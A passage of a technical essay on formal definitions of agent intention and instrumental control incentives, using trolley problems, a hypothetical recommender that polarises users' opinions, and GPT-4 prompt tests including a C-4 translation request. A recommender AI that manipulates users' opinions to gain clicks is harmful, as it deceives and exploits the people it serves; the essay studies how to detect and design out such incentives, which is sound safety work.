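In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) set out to explain how people judge intentions in trolley problems. In the standard case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. If he does, that person's death seems to be a side effect of saving the five.

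The model is an influence diagram of Hank's choice whether to throw the switch. Hank's intention is a smallest set of variables whose removal from the diagram changes his optimal policy, together with the values he foresaw for them. He still throws the switch when the variables for the one person are removed, but not when those for the five are, because throwing it slightly lowers his utility. He therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the one. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man on the loop. The model then implies that Hank intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

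Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about eleven versions of the problem, which varied the number of people on each track and sometimes put Hank's brother on one of them. In every version, participants were more likely to infer that Hank acted to save the people on one track than to kill those on the other. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' answers. But all eleven versions used the simple side track, where killing someone is never a means of saving anyone else, so the correlation is better evidence about how people infer what Hank wants than about how they distinguish means from side effects.

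In the recommender with U = 5 + 4·O − D, removing opinion (O) leaves 5 − D. Neutral posts then become optimal, so by the 2015 definition the recommender intended to polarise the user. However, this answer depends on our choice to drop the O term, because the definition doesn't specify how to handle a function that loses one of its inputs. Everitt and colleagues object that the definition is not properly formalised and may not apply to every diagram.

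### Securing the outcome instead

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, keep the variable in the model and hold it at the value the agent's action gives it. They describe the earlier work as fixing variables too, although the 2015 definition removes them. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been at least as happy to do something else if that outcome had been certain anyway.

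Let d be the agent's decision, and let the reference set contain the other decisions with which we compare it. U_{d′,W_d} is utility if the agent chooses d′ but the variables in a set W keep the values they would have under d. The agent intends to affect X by choosing d if some set W that includes X satisfies

E[U_d] ≤ max over d′ in the reference set of E[U_{d′,W_d}]

and no smaller subset of W does, not even the empty set. The averages use the agent's own probabilities, which can cover different causal models as well as different random inputs.

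In the original recommender, d is polarising and the reference set contains only neutral posts. Polarising posts get 8 clicks. If W is empty, neutral posts get only 5. If W contains only opinion, the user is polarised whatever she reads, and neutral posts get 5 + 4·1 − 0 = 9, which is more than 8. The recommender therefore intends to affect her opinion.

The requirement that W be as small as possible excludes side effects. If polarising posts also made the user lose sleep, securing both the opinion and the lost sleep would still make neutral posts better, but securing the opinion alone would be enough. Securing only the lost sleep would leave neutral posts at 5 clicks. The recommender therefore wouldn't intend to affect her sleep.

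The definition requires the empty set to fail, so the chosen decision must be strictly better than everything in the reference set. In the earlier example, the user clicks only on posts she agrees with and takes her opinions from the posts. Both decisions get one click, so neither is strictly better, and on this definition the recommender intends nothing by choosing either. It still has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion, at least if the alternative decision may depend on the policy.

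W can have several members because an agent may have several reasons, none of which is sufficient on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who chooses between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which raises his utility by 5, and working lowers it by 1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which adds 3, and the second would please his parents, which adds 2. He takes the first, for a total utility of 7.

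If the reference set contains only "no job", he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because having both without working would be worth 8, but either one alone would be worth less than 7. If the reference set contains only the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way and securing her admiration would raise that job's value from 6 to 9. Intention therefore depends on what we think he might have done instead. The recommender is a convenient test because it has only two options, so only one comparison is possible.

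A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending to bring about a particular value of a variable. The agent must intend to affect the variable, the value must be possible under the agent's action, and no other possible value can give higher expected utility. In the original recommender, a polarised opinion is the only possible result of polarising posts, so it meets all three conditions.

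### Outcomes in particular settings

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to that last definition. In their example, half of a platform's users like comedy and half like drama, and the recommender knows each user's taste. Users watch anything that matches their taste, and they watch addictive content whatever their taste. Some users also fall asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender but not one it can cause. The 2018 definition counts only the best possible outcome as intended, so the recommender would intend only the "watching" of sleeping users. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly anticipate the problem. They suggest that when an action has uncertain results, "hopes" is often a better word than "intends", and that it may then make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes.

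Ward and colleagues instead define what an agent intentionally causes in a particular setting of the random inputs. Suppose that it follows policy π. It intentionally causes the value of X in setting ε if there is a set of variables W containing X, a set of settings for each variable in W, and an alternative policy π′ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with each variable in W held in its own settings at the value π would give it]

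The setting ε must be among those chosen for X, and removing any variable or setting must break the inequality. A sleeping user watches under every policy, so guaranteeing that she watches changes nothing, and she is not in the minimal set.

According to Ward and colleagues, a recommender that shows everybody addictive content intentionally causes people to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if people were certain to watch anyway. This depends on which other policy is considered. Always showing comedy would get only half of the waking users to watch, but it would be just as good if the other half were certain to watch too. Matching each user's taste already works as well as addictive content, without that certainty. The intention to get people to watch therefore explains why the recommender doesn't show everyone comedy, but not why it shows them addictive content instead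 of content they like.

The original recommender intentionally causes the polarised opinion, as long as the model has only one setting. With more settings, the minimality condition can give strange results. Suppose the model has two settings, "adult" for nine users in ten and "teenager" for the rest, and everyone responds to posts in the same way. If we secure the polarised opinion for adults only, neutral posts average 5 + 4·0.9 = 8.6 clicks, which is more than 8. Taking opinion by itself, the only minimal set contains just the adult setting. The recommender then intentionally polarises adults but not teenagers, though it shows both the same posts for the same reason. If we divide the users into ten equally common types, any eight types form a minimal set, so the recommender intentionally polarises everyone.

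### Two different switches

When a recommender has two options, we test for intention by switching the posts and keeping the opinion that the recommender's actual choice produces. We test for an instrumental control incentive by keeping the posts and switching the opinion. The table applies both tests to six functions. The intention column is correct under both the 2018 and the 2024 definitions, assuming O = D and no relevant random inputs.

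| Clicks or reward | Posts chosen | Result now | Switch only the posts | Switch only the opinion | Intention on opinion | Incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4·O − D | polarising | 8 | 9 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 5 + 2·O − 3·D | neutral | 5 | 2 | 7 | no | yes |
| 5 + 2·O + D | polarising | 8 | 7 | 6 | no | yes |
| 5 + D | polarising | 6 | 5 | 6 | no | no |
| 5 + D − 3·D·O | neutral | 5 | 6 | 5 | yes | no |
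| 5 + 4·max(D, O) − D | polarising | 8 | 9 | 8 | yes | no |

There is an intention when switching only the posts gives at least as good a result as now, and an incentive when switching only the opinion gives a different result. (In every row, the chosen posts are strictly better than the others, so the empty set fails as required.)

With the reward 5 + 2·O − 3·D, the recommender neither polarises the user nor intends to. It doesn't intend to keep her moderate either, because polarising posts would earn even less reward if she were certain to stay moderate. If the reward is instead predicted from the user's original opinion, and she slightly prefers polarising posts, it is 5 + D. The recommender then polarises her, but the change in her opinion is neither intended nor a source of reward. With the reward 5 − D, it leaves her moderate, and her opinion is again neither intended nor a source of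 reward.

When clicks are 5 + 2·O + D, two of the three clicks gained by polarising depend on the user's opinion. The recommender still doesn't intend to change her opinion, because securing it would leave neutral posts one click short of polarising ones. If the modeller gives the direct appeal of the posts its own variable, E = D, the clicks become 5 + 2·O + E. Securing both O and E then brings neutral posts up to 8 clicks, and neither is enough alone, so the recommender now intends to affect both, although nothing about the recommender or the user has changed. The incentive on opinion is present in both versions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables. In their version of the looping track, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the two, and intends to kill him if a single variable covers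 both.

The last two functions give an intention without an incentive. With 5 + D − 3·D·O, polarising posts add one click but also polarise the user, which removes three. The recommender therefore shows neutral posts in order to keep her moderate. But when the posts are neutral, her opinion doesn't affect her clicks, so there is no incentive on it.

The other case, 5 + 4·max(D, O) − D, is harder to judge. Polarising posts attract the extra clicks even from a moderate user, so the recommender would have shown them even if they could never change anyone's opinion. That seems to count against saying that it shows them in order to polarise her. But it would switch to neutral posts if she were going to be polarised anyway, and the formal definitions test for this switch. The answer can therefore depend on whether "the action has no effect on the outcome" means that the outcome is certain or that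 it is impossible. If we again treat removal as setting O to 0, the 2015 method makes polarisation impossible and finds no intention. If we had used 1 for a moderate opinion and 0 for a polarised one, the same method would have made polarisation certain and found an intention.

Everitt and colleagues call the 2015 concept of intention more refined than the instrumental control incentive because it includes only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. However, it isn't a narrower version of the incentive, because it can also identify an intention where there is no incentive. This happens when utility is 5 + D − 3·D·O, because removing opinion (O) changes which posts are optimal.

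In the trolley problem, there is an instrumental control incentive on an outcome the agent doesn't intend. Suppose that utility is minus the number of deaths. Hank throws the switch, the man on the side track dies, and utility is −1. If only the man's fate were what it would have been with the switch untouched, he would live and utility would be 0, so there is an instrumental control incentive on his death. Hank doesn't intend the death, because even if it were certain to happen whatever he did, he would have no reason to leave the switch alone. Moral philosophy treats this death as a standard example of a side effect. In the sense used for the incentive, however, a side effect must leave the agent's utility unaffected, and this death affects Hank's utility because he would prefer the man to live.

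An instrumental control incentive on a variable X concerns whether, given how the agent acts, a different decision could change its utility through X. An intention concerns whether the effect on X explains why the agent chose that decision over others. The incentive also applies to a variable, while an intention can apply to a particular value, such as a polarised opinion.

### What the theorems establish

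Ward and colleagues draw much the same distinction, but they prove that a diagram permits intention under the same condition as it permits the incentive. If an agent intentionally causes a value of X, a directed path must run from its decision through X to a utility. Conversely, for every diagram with such a path, there are functions and a policy under which the agent intentionally causes a value of X.

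Both halves of the proof resemble the proofs for the incentive. If there is no such path, holding X at its value under π can't change utility, so X could be dropped from W and isn't in any minimal set. If there is one, the variables along it can copy the decision.

Ward and colleagues call this a key result showing that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. They prove the correspondence only for diagrams. In a given model, an intention can occur without an incentive, and an incentive without an intention, as the counterexamples in the table show. The shared condition can still be used to rule out both. *MONA* (2025), for instance, proposes training an agent to optimise only one step ahead, with an added reward for approval, and proves that the resulting diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on later states. By Ward and colleagues' theorem, an agent with that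 diagram can't intentionally cause those states either.

They also prove that an agent that intentionally causes an outcome is an actual cause of it in its own model of the world, which may be wrong. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. We therefore need a model of the agent's beliefs to judge its intention, but a model of the actual environment to predict which variables its utility depends on.

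### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Researchers usually can't inspect an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition, in which we secure an outcome in the real environment and check whether the agent changes its policy. As before, the secured variables and settings must be minimal. The behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative. Few real systems are likely to meet these conditions exactly.

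They first apply the test to published results on CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. Earlier researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not its intention, or at least not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural test it did intend to get the coin.

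Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by adding to the prompt a sentence that secured some outcome. In one conversation, they told it to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and kept hinting if the user said "apple", but stopped if the user had already said "banana". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then, once that had worked, towards "banana". This is the closest of their demonstrations to an instrumental goal, because getting the user to say "monkey" was a means to getting them to say "banana".

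In another conversation, a user feared he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. The evidence is weaker than that from the banana conversations, because the added sentence also changes what counts as good advice. Ward and colleagues offer these conversations as demonstrations, and treat a policy as changed when the meaning of the response changes.

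Ward and colleagues also report a case where the test goes wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence both guaranteed that the user would know how to make C-4 and named the explosive, so the test can't separate the two effects. A second prompt that named C-4 without claiming to know how to make it would help separate them. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the first refusal would be no evidence about what it had intended.

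## What the definition assumes about causes, and what experiments can show

To calculate U_{X_d}, we combine the agent's actual decision with the value that X would take under a different decision d. We can't observe both in a single case. If a user reads polarising posts, for example, we can't observe the opinion she would have formed from neutral ones. Statisticians call such a quantity "cross-world" because it combines facts from two mutually exclusive courses of events.

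In the models so far, the structural functions supplied the missing value. With a real system, someone has to find out what those functions are. Experiments reveal more about them than records of past behaviour do, but for some systems even a complete set of experiments can't show whether there is an incentive.

### Two diagrams that fit the same records

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of a situation where they assume X affects utility. Only one diagram has an arrow from X to utility. Both give the same probabilities under every policy, so records of the agent's behaviour can't show which is correct. But only the diagram with the arrow correctly shows that X has an instrumental control incentive and positive value of control.

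The recommender has the same ambiguity, because the click functions 5 + 4·O − D and 5 + 3·D fit the same records. The user's opinion has an incentive and positive value of control only under the first function. If opinion affects clicks, an analyst who picks the simpler function will wrongly conclude that it has neither.

Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form doesn't exclude the wrong diagram, because everything that responds to the decision is downstream of it in both diagrams. Everitt and colleagues therefore require a diagram to show the full causal structure. They add that the weaker notions of causality common in work on influence diagrams become equivalent to the full one if each variable has its own decision as a direct cause. In the recommender example, this means considering what would happen if somebody set the user's opinion directly. With neutral posts and a polarised opinion,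 she would click 9 times if the function is 5 + 4·O − D and 5 times if it is 5 + 3·D, so we can distinguish the two functions by experiment.

### When experiments are enough

An experiment that sets users' opinions shows how their clicks respond, but it doesn't show which opinion a particular user would have had after reading other posts. Pearl illustrates the difficulty with a patient who takes aspirin when he gets a drug. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take if treated, we have to treat him, and then he is no longer untreated. As Robins and Greenland pointed out, we would have to test the same people twice. Randomising two separate groups doesn't solve this problem.

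We can still estimate the average of U_{X_d} under certain conditions. Let d* be the actual decision, and let U_{d*,x} be utility when the decision is d* and somebody sets X to x. If U_{d*,x} is statistically independent of X_d for every x, then

E[U_{X_d}] = the sum over x of E[U_{d*,x}] · Pr(X_d = x)

An experiment that randomises the decision gives the probabilities of X_d. A second experiment, which can use different participants, sets both the decision and X and gives the averages of U_{d*,x}.

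The independence can fail when users differ. In the earlier model, posts swayed only unsettled users, and a polarised opinion added clicks only for settled ones. For that model, the formula gives 5.75 instead of the correct 5 because it multiplies averages taken over different users.

Pearl proves that the formula works if we apply it separately to groups within which the independence holds, and then average over the groups. The variables that define the groups must not be affected by the decision or by X. Here S, whether a user's views are settled, meets these conditions, and applying the formula separately to the two kinds of user gives 5.

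Without experiments, we need further assumptions. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four, based on Pearl's analysis. In the terms used here, the first three are that the recorded variables must account for any common causes of the decision and utility, of X and utility, and of the decision and X. The fourth, cross-world independence, is that U_{d*,x} and X_d are independent among people with the same recorded characteristics.

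Two of these assumptions are easy to meet when the decision-maker is an artificial agent. Its decision depends only on its context and its own random input, so comparing cases with the same context controls for anything that influences both the decision and either X or utility. The records must also contain more than one decision, because an optimal recommender that always shows polarising posts leaves no evidence about neutral ones.

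Cross-world independence is the controversial assumption. If d and d* were the same decision, we could test it by comparing users who became polarised after reading the posts with users whose opinion an experimenter had set. But when the decisions differ, we cannot check whether the users whom polarising posts would sway are also the ones who would click more on neutral posts if they were polarised.

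The independence can follow from the assumptions of a structural causal model. Pearl shows that it holds without any grouping if the random inputs are independent and the mediator consists of all the variables, other than the decision, that directly affect utility. But an instrumental control incentive usually concerns just one of these variables.

### The recanting witness

Suppose a variable R responds to the decision and affects utility both through X and by a path that avoids X. In U_{X_d}, the path through X uses the value R would have under d, while the other path uses R's actual value. Avin and colleagues call R a "recanting witness" because, like a witness who changes their story, it takes different values on the two paths.

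An incentive on X depends on the decision's effect on utility along the paths through X. Experiments provably can't determine this effect if a variable between the decision and X also affects utility by a route that avoids X. If there is no such variable and the random inputs are independent, experiments can determine the effect.

One medical example concerns AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In the model, all of these variables except headaches affect survival directly. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Experiments can't answer this in general, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. They can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because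 headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

The earlier model with partisan groups also has a recanting witness for an incentive on group membership. It is the user's opinion, which affects her clicks both directly and through the number of groups she joins. An incentive on opinion has no recanting witness, since the posts affect her opinion directly. We could still calculate U_{G_0} = 8 because every user's opinion matched the posts. Once opinions also depend on chance, two models can give the same results for every experiment but different values for the nested counterfactual.

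### A coin that experiments cannot settle

The following example, worked out here, shows how far the disagreement can go. It is a relative of a construction that Avin and colleagues use in their proof. The decision D is 0 or 1 and has an arrow to W. X copies W, and the agent earns 1 if they match:

X = W

U = 1 if W = X, and 0 otherwise

The random input of W is a fair coin C, which is 0 or 1. In the ignoring model, W = C whatever the agent's decision D. In the flipping model, W = C if D = 0 and W = 1 − C if D = 1.

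Suppose the agent decides 0 and the coin lands on 1, so W and X are both 1. To find U_{X_1}, we ask what X would have been if the agent had decided 1. In the ignoring model, X would still have been 1, which matches the actual W, so utility is 1. In the flipping model, X would have been 0, which doesn't match, so utility is 0. The two models differ in the same way if the coin lands on 0 or the agent decides 1.

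| What we do | Ignoring model | Flipping model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or set D | W is 0 or 1 with equal probability, U = 1 | the same |
| Set W | X copies it, U = 1 | the same |
| Set X | W is 0 or 1 with equal probability, U averages ½ | the same |
| Set both W and X | U = 1 if they match, otherwise 0 | the same |
| Let X alone respond to the other decision | U = 1 | U = 0 |

Setting D as well as the other variables does not help distinguish the two models. They differ only in the function for W, and in both, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either decision. All experiments therefore give the same distributions in both models, yet only the flipping model has an instrumental control incentive on X.

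Both decisions always earn 1, so every policy is optimal. The incentive in the flipping model therefore exists only if the alternative decision may depend on the policy. We can remove this complication by adding 0.1·D to utility, which makes D = 1 the only optimal decision, with a utility of 1.1. If D stayed at 1 but X took the value it would have under D = 0, utility would still be 1.1 in the ignoring model but only 0.1 in the flipping model. Every experiment would still give the same results in both models.

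The earlier explanation of U_{X_d} in terms of two copies of the decision doesn't work here either. One copy, A, acts through X, and the other acts in all other ways. A can change X only by changing W, which also affects utility directly. If A turns the coin over, W and X change together and still match, so utility stays at 1 even in the flipping model.

Separating the paths therefore requires splitting W as well as D, just as opinion had to be split in the model with partisan groups. One version of W depends on A and is an input to X, and the other depends on B and is an input to utility. The two versions must share a coin toss. In the flipping model, they then differ whenever A and B differ, which gives the correct utility of 0. If each version had its own toss, they would match half the time in both models.

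### How much experiments can still reveal

One might object that the ignoring model doesn't need an arrow from D to W, and that a careful modeller would leave it out. But Avin and colleagues' own pair of models has the same problem even though the decision matters in both. The random input of W has three equally likely values:

| Random input | W under D = 0 and D = 1, first version | W under D = 0 and D = 1, second version |
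|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In both versions, W is 1 with probability ⅔ under D = 0 and ⅓ under D = 1, so experiments can't distinguish them. But the decision always changes W in the first version, and only a third of the time in the second. If X again copies W and the agent gets utility 1 when X and W match, the average of U_{X_d} for the other decision is 0 in the first version and ⅔ in the second.

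The actual utility is 1 in both versions, so both have an incentive on X. Experiments can establish that the incentive exists, though not how much utility depends on it, because the probability of W = 1 couldn't fall from ⅔ to ⅓ unless the decision changed W at least one time in three. With the fair coin, the decision could change W anywhere from never to always, so experiments don't show whether there is an incentive.

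*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) notes that when the treatment, mediator and outcome are all binary, observable data give bounds on natural direct and indirect effects without assuming cross-world independence.

A further assumption can narrow the bounds to a single answer. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* mentions monotonicity, which here would mean that D = 1 never changes W from 0 to 1. Only the ignoring model would then fit the fair coin, since any change from 1 to 0 would lower the probability that W = 1. In the pair from Avin and colleagues, only the second version would remain. They also note that the problem doesn't arise in linear models, where switching the decision shifts W by the same amount for everyone. These assumptions may be reasonable for a particular system, but the experiments don't establish them.

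### Objections and replacements

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* describes a long-running dispute between sceptics and advocates of such structural models. The sceptics mainly object that no experiment can enforce cross-world independence, so none can refute it. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* cites Robins and Richardson (2010) among critics who call these assumptions unverifiable and "conceptually opaque". Dawid's reservation about functional models is that data can't distinguish between functions that imply the same probabilities, and this applies to the coin.

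*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), which Dawid wrote with Vanessa Didelez and Sara Geneletti, replaces individual counterfactuals with random interventions on the mediator. We draw each user's opinion at random from the distribution that other posts produce, rather than giving her the opinion she herself would have had under those posts. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that effects defined this way need no cross-world assumptions, and that experiments can in principle refute claims about them. However, this changes the meaning of "direct" and "indirect", which can lead to counter-intuitive results.

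In the model with settled users, suppose we keep the posts neutral and draw opinions at random from the distribution under polarising posts. Three in four settled users then become polarised, although no post could have polarised them, and average clicks rise from 5 to 5.75. A definition of incentives based on random draws would therefore imply an incentive on opinion, even though the recommender can't change any user's clicks through opinion.

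In the coin example, the new definition makes the opposite error. A randomly drawn X matches W half the time under either decision, so switching the distribution from one decision to the other changes nothing, and the flipping model has no incentive under this definition. We could measure everything the definition requires, but we would no longer be testing whether the agent depends on its own influence over X.

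Robins and Richardson proposed another approach, which keeps the original question but changes the treatment. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) describes it as splitting a treatment into two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that affects the outcome without affecting the mediator. The components always occur together in ordinary treatment, but if we can separate them, we can give people one without the other and observe the result in a single world. Robins and Richardson showed that this separation identifies the natural indirect effect without assuming cross-world independence.

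In the original recommender example, the warning label that stops polarising posts from changing opinions offers a good reply to the objection that U_{X_d} has no practical meaning. If the label has no other effect, the clicks on labelled polarising posts are exactly U_{O_0}, so the platform can measure the nested counterfactual by adding labels. It can also check whether opinions stay the same, as the label intends.

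Pearl considered a similar approach in 2001. He thought one could represent such options as values of variables in a more detailed model, but that doing so was unnatural and his own method made it unnecessary. For the recommender, the detailed model is useful because the platform can use it to work out what to build.

However, separable components don't help with a recanting witness unless we can also divide the witness. In the coin example, any component of the decision that affects X must also change W, which changes utility along the other path. When the components exist and there is no recanting witness, separable effects and nested counterfactuals agree.

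### What a designer can know

Someone who knows all the functions can calculate U_{X_d} without an experiment. In a simulation, she can save the random inputs, change the decision and run the same simulated user again. This amounts to testing the same person twice, which was impossible with Pearl's patients. In the coin example, rerunning the simulation shows whether the decision turns the coin over.

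But if the designer built the simulation to reproduce experimental results, many other sets of functions would have reproduced them too. The ignoring and flipping models fit equally well. She might also, perhaps without thinking about it, have the code draw a fresh random number for each possible decision. The values of W under the two decisions would then match half the time, and U_{X_d} for the other decision would average ½. Whether she calculated 1, ½ or 0 would depend on how she wrote the simulation, and she couldn't tell from the data which was right.

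Designers of real systems are usually in between. They know how the system calculates its reward, because they wrote that part, but they don't know the function that determines a user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires knowing the causal relationships, but say this is less of a problem for incentive design because many of them follow from the design of the agent and its objective.

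That knowledge is often enough to rule out an incentive. When the reward is the number of clicks predicted from a user's original opinion, no path leads from her changed opinion to the reward, so the designer doesn't have to choose between models like the two coins. Cross-world assumptions matter only if the diagram has a path from the decision through the variable to utility.

Showing that an incentive exists is harder. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a recommender might favour posts that stir strong emotions, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. Suppose those emotions also change the user's opinion. Emotion then affects clicks both directly and through opinion, so emotion is a recanting witness for an incentive on opinion. Experiments with posts, emotions and opinions might then not settle whether that incentive exists.

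The designer could instead test emotion and opinion together, using Carey's version of the definition for sets of variables. If both respond to the other posts, emotion no longer has to take two different values, and experiments can determine the result as long as there is no other witness. But the result may differ from the one for opinion alone. In both coin models, W and X would still match if they responded together, so there is no incentive on the pair, even though the flipping model has one on X.

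It may also be possible to observe what the model treats as chance. Someone who looks at the coin after the toss but before the agent decides, and again after the decision, can see whether D = 1 turns it over. She has to assume that the coin would otherwise have stayed as it was, which is reasonable for a coin on a table. The same assumption is much less safe for the recommender, because a user's opinion can change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the posts.

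The distinction between the coin models doesn't affect predictions of what the agent will do now, because every policy earns the same expected utility in both, so the same policies are optimal. It would matter if engineers changed the system so that X copied the coin before the agent acted, while utility still compared X with W afterwards. An agent that always decides D = 1 would then still earn 1 in the ignoring model but nothing in the flipping model.

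## Several decisions and several agents

The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers models with one decision. Calculating U_{X_d} requires a structural function for every variable except that decision, and a second decision has none until an agent supplies a policy for it. Whether there is an instrumental control incentive on a given variable can therefore depend on that policy.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the definition when there are several decisions. We can fix the policies for all but one decision and analyse that one, or we can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues noted that earlier work had already reduced several decisions to one by filling in policies for the rest.

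### A recommender that picks two posts

Suppose the recommender shows a user two posts in a row. D1 and D2 are 0 for a neutral post and 1 for a polarising one. The first post shapes the user's opinion O, and the second exploits it:

O = D1

clicks on the first post = 5 − D1

clicks on the second post = 5 + 4·O·D2 − D2

A polarising second post gains three clicks from a polarised user and loses one from a moderate user. Utility is the total number of clicks:

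| First post | Second post | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| polarising | neutral | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| neutral | polarising | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| polarising | polarising | 4 + 8 = 12 |

The best policy is to polarise twice. With the second post fixed as polarising, polarising is still optimal for the first. If the first post stayed polarising but the user's opinion were what it would be after a neutral one, she would click 4 times on each post, for a total of 8 instead of 12. The first decision therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion. The second decision has none, because it comes too late to affect it.

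The result depends on which policy we hold fixed. If the second post is always neutral, opinion has no effect on clicks, so the first decision has no incentive on it. A recommender that improved one decision at a time could get stuck with two neutral posts, since changing either one alone lowers the total from 10 clicks to 9. An analyst who held that policy fixed would find no incentive on opinion, although changing both posts together would gain two clicks and create an incentive.

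Holding the second post fixed also overstates how much the recommender relies on the user's opinion. The total of 8 assumes the recommender still shows a polarising second post to a user who is now moderate. If it could adapt its second decision, it would switch to a neutral post and the total would be 9.

The other method treats the pair of posts as one decision with four options. If choosing two neutral posts affected only the opinion, the total would again be 8, so there is an incentive on opinion. This method always includes the gain from changing both posts together.

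However, the analysis no longer shows which post the incentive belongs to. Suppose the headline of the second post changes the user's opinion before she decides whether to click, so that O = D2. The best choice is now a neutral post followed by a polarising one, which gets 13 clicks, and there is still an incentive on opinion. The result of the analysis is the same as before, even though designers who want to remove the incentive would have to change how the system picks the second post.

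The decision context also disappears, because the agent chooses its policy before it observes anything. If posts sway only unsettled users and the recommender can recognise those users, the analysis finds an incentive on opinion but doesn't show that it arises only with them.

### Four versions of the incentive

The June 2025 revision of the 2020 paper outlines a generalisation to several decisions. In the 2024 draft, Carey builds on the method of holding policies fixed. We pick one decision and supply a decision rule, the part of a policy that covers a single decision, for each of the others. This leaves a single-decision model, to which the usual definition applies. Carey then distinguishes four versions of the incentive, according to which rules for the other decisions have to produce it. "A" stands for all and "E" for exists:

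| Version | The incentive is present when the other decisions follow |
|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | any rules at all |
| A-optimal | the rules from any optimal policy |
| E-optimal | the rules from at least one optimal policy |
| E-pre-optimal | at least one set of rules |

An optimal policy here is one that maximises expected utility across all the decisions together. Each version implies the ones below it in the table.

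Carey illustrates the difference with a combination lock that opens only if both digits are 9. An agent sets the first digit and then the second, and its utility is 1 if the lock opens. Every optimal policy sets the first digit to 9, and the second digit then determines whether the lock opens, so the second decision has an A-optimal incentive on the second digit. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the incentive isn't A-pre-optimal. The first decision of the two-post recommender likewise has an A-optimal incentive on opinion, but that incentive would disappear if the second post were neutral.

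The A-optimal and E-optimal versions can differ when more than one policy is optimal. Suppose the recommender sees the user's opinion before it picks the second post, and its utility is 1 if that post matches her opinion and 0 otherwise. As before, O = D1. One optimal policy polarises her and then shows a polarising post whatever her opinion. A moderate opinion would then reduce utility to 0, so the first decision has an incentive on opinion under this policy. Another optimal policy polarises her and then matches the second post to her opinion. Utility would then be 1 even if she had stayed moderate, so the first decision has no such incentive under this policy. The incentive is therefore E-optimal but not A-optimal.

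The two E versions matter more to a designer who wants to exclude the incentive. Training could settle on either of these policies, and only one gives the first decision an incentive to control what the user thinks. The pre-optimal versions are relevant early in training, when the other decisions may still follow poor rules.

### What a diagram can rule out

One direction of the path condition for a single decision carries over to several decisions. Carey treats every other decision as an ordinary variable. If no directed path runs from the chosen decision through X to a utility, the chosen decision can't have any of the four versions of the incentive on X. This follows from the single-decision theorem, because the other decision rules are functions that an agent supplies.

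If there is a path, some functions and rules produce the E-pre-optimal version. For the stronger versions, Carey proves only that a missing path excludes them. It follows from his definitions that the path condition can't be both necessary and sufficient for all four versions. In a diagram where the first post affects the user's opinion, the second decision observes that opinion, and clicks depend only on the second post, a path runs from the first post through opinion and the second post to clicks. But some optimal policy ignores the user's opinion and always shows whichever second post gets the most clicks, so neither A version can occur. The E-optimal version can occur if a polarising second post yields utility 1, a neutral one yields 0, and the second decision's rule matches the post to the user's opinion. Using the first post to polarise her is then optimal, and utility depends on having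 done so.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues report a complete diagram condition for several decisions, but it concerns the value of observing a variable, and it applies to a single agent that remembers enough of its past. It is also unknown how often a control incentive is present when the diagram allows one.

### An actor and its critic

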